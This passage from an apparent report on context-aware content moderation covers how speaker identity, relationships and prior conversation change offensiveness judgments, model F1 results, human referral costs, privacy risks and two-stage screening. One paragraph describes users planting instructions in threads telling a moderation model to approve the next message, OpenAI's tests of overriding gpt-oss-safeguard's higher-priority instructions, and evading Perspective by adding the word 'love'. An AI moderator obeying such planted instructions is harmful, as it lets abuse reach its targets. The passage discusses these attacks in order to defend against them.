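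The raters were asked to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, but the study does not mention telling the models this. Some of the low agreement may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor judgement. Group membership matters a great deal to people when they judge such posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of these posts, raters said whether they would report each one if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. A statistical model trained to predict their answers relied on the author's membership more often than on any other feature, although membership mattered more for some slurs than for others.

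A model given social context may not use it well. Dorn and colleagues gave five language models posts containing reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in three ways: alone, with the author's identity, and with the identity plus an instruction to reason step by step. Even the last version brought only limited improvement.

*Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) varied the relationship between speakers instead of their identity. When a mother tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me", it can be a plea made in grief or one more attempt to control her. GPT-4 wrote dialogues between relatives, partners and friends, and two backstories for each, one that made a chosen character look better and one that made them look worse. Ninety-one people rated 120 of the dialogues, and each person read only favorable backstories or only unfavorable ones. The unfavorable backstories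 made people judge the character's remarks as more problematic, by 0.23 standard deviations for single remarks and 0.55 for the whole conversation.

The models had to find the remarks that people called problematic. The table gives their F1 in percent.

| Model and backstory | Remark only | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, kind | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
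| GPT-4o, unkind | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4, kind | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4, unkind | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, kind | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unkind | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

Adding the conversation helped in all six cases, and five of the gains were statistically clear. Adding the backstory helped in four cases, but only GPT-4o's gain with unkind backstories was statistically clear. Llama 4 and Gemini did much worse with unkind backstories than with none. A model that treats everything an unkind character says as hostile would lose accuracy in this way, but F1 alone is not enough to confirm that this happened. The raters agreed only moderately, which keeps every score low. All three models are also well behind the current ones, so the newest may not fail in the same way.

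*ModelCitizens* supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. It scores systems against labels from members of the targeted group, and every system was less accurate on posts with added context than on the full test set. Those posts may simply have been harder to classify.

### Predicting when the conversation matters

Most messages keep their label when raters read the conversation, so a site could save effort by retrieving it only for messages that are likely to change. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to find these messages from their text alone. "Keep the hell out" looks like an attack, but it is harmless as an answer to somebody who has asked for the title of a film with "hell out" in it. For each news comment, they calculated

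δ = s(out) − s(in)

where s(out) is the share of raters who called the comment toxic without its parent and s(in) is the share who did so with it. A positive δ means that the parent made the comment look better. They then trained BERT to predict δ without the parent.

The model reached an AUC of about 80 percent, meaning it ranked a context-sensitive comment above one that was not about four times in five. A version that was also given the parent comment did no better. Xenos and colleagues suggest that it is already clear from a reply like "NO!!" that its meaning depends on something else.

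They also used the model to pick the 250 comments most likely to be sensitive from about two million, and had raters label these with their parents. Of the 250, 39.6 percent were sensitive, compared with 17.2 percent of 250 random comments. Both shares are higher than the 5.3 percent of labels that changed in the original study, because a comment's score can shift without crossing the line between toxic and non-toxic. A moderator who used the model to choose which parents to read would find more than twice as many cases where the parent mattered as one who chose at random, but a working site would gain less because it would have to select many more than one comment in 8,000.

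When Xenos and colleagues sorted comments into two classes, they counted a comment as sensitive if δ was larger than the raters' combined margin of error. As written, this rule includes only comments that look less offensive once the parent is read, so the scores cover only half of the problem. An AUC of 80 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles replies such as "A brick is more effective", which look harmless until somebody reads the parent.

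The model may also have learned to recognise comments that raters disagree about, which would get different scores from different groups of raters even without added context. But raters said the parent comment was useful more often for the selected comments than for random ones, so the model had found at least some real dependence on context. Xenos and colleagues propose using the model to tell moderators when to read the parent comment and to collect better training data. In both uses, a wrong guess only wastes some reading time.

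### Leaving the decision to a person

A system that may refer cases to people has three options, and the cheapest depends on the probability p that the message is offensive. Let a be the cost of removing a harmless message, b the cost of leaving an offensive one up, and r the cost of a review. If reviewers always decide correctly, the site should refer a message whenever

r < min(a(1 − p), bp)

With a = b = 1 and r = 0.1, this means referring everything with a p between 0.1 and 0.9.

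The discussion of the text-only ceiling used an invented example of 10,000 messages. Of these, 600 had mixed texts, meaning the same words were offensive in some uses and not in others, and 40 percent of the uses were offensive. The best text-only system made 349 mistakes, including 240 on the mixed messages. If moderators read those 600 messages within their conversations and judge 90 percent of them correctly, the total falls to 169 mistakes. At three minutes per message, this takes 30 hours, compared with 500 hours to review all 10,000 the same way.

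The rule works only if p is accurate, and missing context can make a classifier give a high probability to the wrong label. If only 30 percent of uses of "You are an idiot" are insults, but a classifier trained on out-of-context labels gives the phrase a score of 0.95, the site will remove it without review because 1 − 0.95 is less than 0.1. The system needs a signal other than p to show when a decisive fact is missing.

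In their ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues say the tool should accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. It should report when that information is missing instead of scoring the message as though context were irrelevant. They also want the score to reflect how much people agree about a message. They did not build or test such a tool. They note that models like Llama Guard and ShieldGemma offer only part of what they ask for, because users can supply a definition of harm but its quality depends on whoever writes the prompt.

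A tool could judge each message twice, once as if it were sent between friends and once as if between strangers, and ask for a review only if the verdicts differed. "Have a nice day" would pass both times. Warning about every message with missing facts would be useless, since almost every message lacks some. Judging each message twice would at least double the computation, and it would work only if the model used the relationship sensibly, which the models in Shen and colleagues' study often did not.

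Some systems, by design, do not report uncertainty. Under the private-messaging prompt, the model must answer 1 if it is absolutely sure of harassment and 0 otherwise, so an uncertain case gets the same answer as a harmless message. Berezin and colleagues would count this as a failure, since they want systems to report such uncertainty.

A referral also needs a reviewer who can read the conversation, and the site must decide whether to hide the message until it is reviewed. Hiding it could keep a harmless joke hidden while it waits in the queue, but leaving it up could expose the target to a real threat.

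### Privacy, manipulation and unequal treatment

Information that would help a classifier can also harm the people it describes. Hartmann and colleagues warn that their own proposal would increase the personal data held about authors and targets, many of whom belong to the groups a leak would harm most. A field showing who may use an anti-gay slur carries the same risk as a guess about users' sexuality, because either creates a record of who is gay. European data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

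Berezin and colleagues likewise recommend collecting as little data as possible and not guessing protected characteristics unless necessary and justified. Some kinds of context are much less intrusive than others. If a public comment is a reply, the comment it answers is already public. A site can also check whether two users follow each other when a message arrives, without storing the answer. Private messages are the hardest case, because a system that needs the thread has to process everything two people said to each other, even when neither has complained.

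People can fake conversations as well as profiles. A harasser with two accounts can stage a friendly exchange of slurs in a thread where the real target will read it. Someone can also provoke a person, delete the provocation and report the angry reply, which then looks unprompted. The platform could keep deleted messages to prevent this, but it would be storing text that users wanted to erase. A mutual follow is harder to fake because the target has to agree to it.

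Threads also give people more room to write instructions to the model, such as a line telling it to approve the next message. OpenAI tested whether users could make its gpt-oss-safeguard models output a phrase that higher-priority instructions prohibited. The attempts failed in 73 percent of cases with the larger model and 51 percent with the smaller one. These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates may not apply to moderation. Users can also evade text-only classifiers. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention a 2018 finding that adding a word such as "love" to an offensive post was enough to get it past Perspective.

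A system that uses context will sometimes allow one user's message and remove an identically worded one from another user. The second user may consider this unfair, particularly if the site cannot explain the decision without revealing something about the first user. Users can more easily understand a rule about words alone in advance, and more easily appeal decisions based on it. But applying one rule to everybody can also affect groups unequally, as it did with speakers of African American English. A site can more easily defend treating two users differently if the decision depends on something both can check, such as whether the addressee had blocked the sender, than if it depends on a guess about ethnicity.

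### Text-only screening as a first filter

Checking every message with its context would also be slow and expensive. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with pictures per minute when given the full policy, or 70,600 a day. People posted roughly 51 million English tweets on an ordinary day in 2022, so keeping up with them at that speed would take more than 700 copies of the setup. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, and at that rate a day's tweets would cost about $625,000. Text without pictures would be cheaper to process, but adding the threads would raise the cost again.

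To avoid most of this extra computation, OpenAI uses two stages. Small, fast classifiers with high recall select content that might matter, and a slower reasoning model checks only that. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of all computing in some of its recent launches. A social media site could use a text-only classifier as the first stage and retrieve the conversation only for the messages it selects. The site would need no personal data for the other messages and would not delay them.

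The relabelled tweets and Wikipedia comments show how this might work. Suppose the first stage exactly reproduces the labels of raters who saw no context, and the second stage exactly reproduces those of raters who did.

| | Tweets | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages | 8,018 | 250 |
| Sent to the second stage | 1,472 (18%) | 11 (4%) |
| False alarms that the second stage corrects | about 870 | 4 |
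| Offensive messages found | about 600 of 800 | 7 of 16 |

The second stage removes every false alarm, and the site retrieves few conversations. But the second stage cannot recover a message that the first stage misses, so the first stage's recall limits the whole system. On Wikipedia, the system would miss more than half of the comments that raters called toxic in context. Lowering the first stage's threshold would recover some of them, but it would not help much with "A brick is more effective", because a threshold low enough to catch that sentence would also catch a lot of advice about building walls.

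Text-only screening is therefore a reasonable first step if flagged messages get a closer look rather than a penalty, and if the second stage has access to the conversation and can use it. The site also needs another way to catch offensive messages with harmless wording, such as reports from recipients. To estimate how many offensive messages the screening misses, the site has to read a random sample of the passed messages in their conversations. Where a rule concerns only words, as on a children's site that bans all swearing, no second stage is needed.

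Screening works worst against harassment that avoids hostile language. If a woman's former partner writes "Nice red coat today" every morning, no text-only filter with a workable threshold will send his messages to the second stage, so that stage will never receive the thread that shows what they mean.
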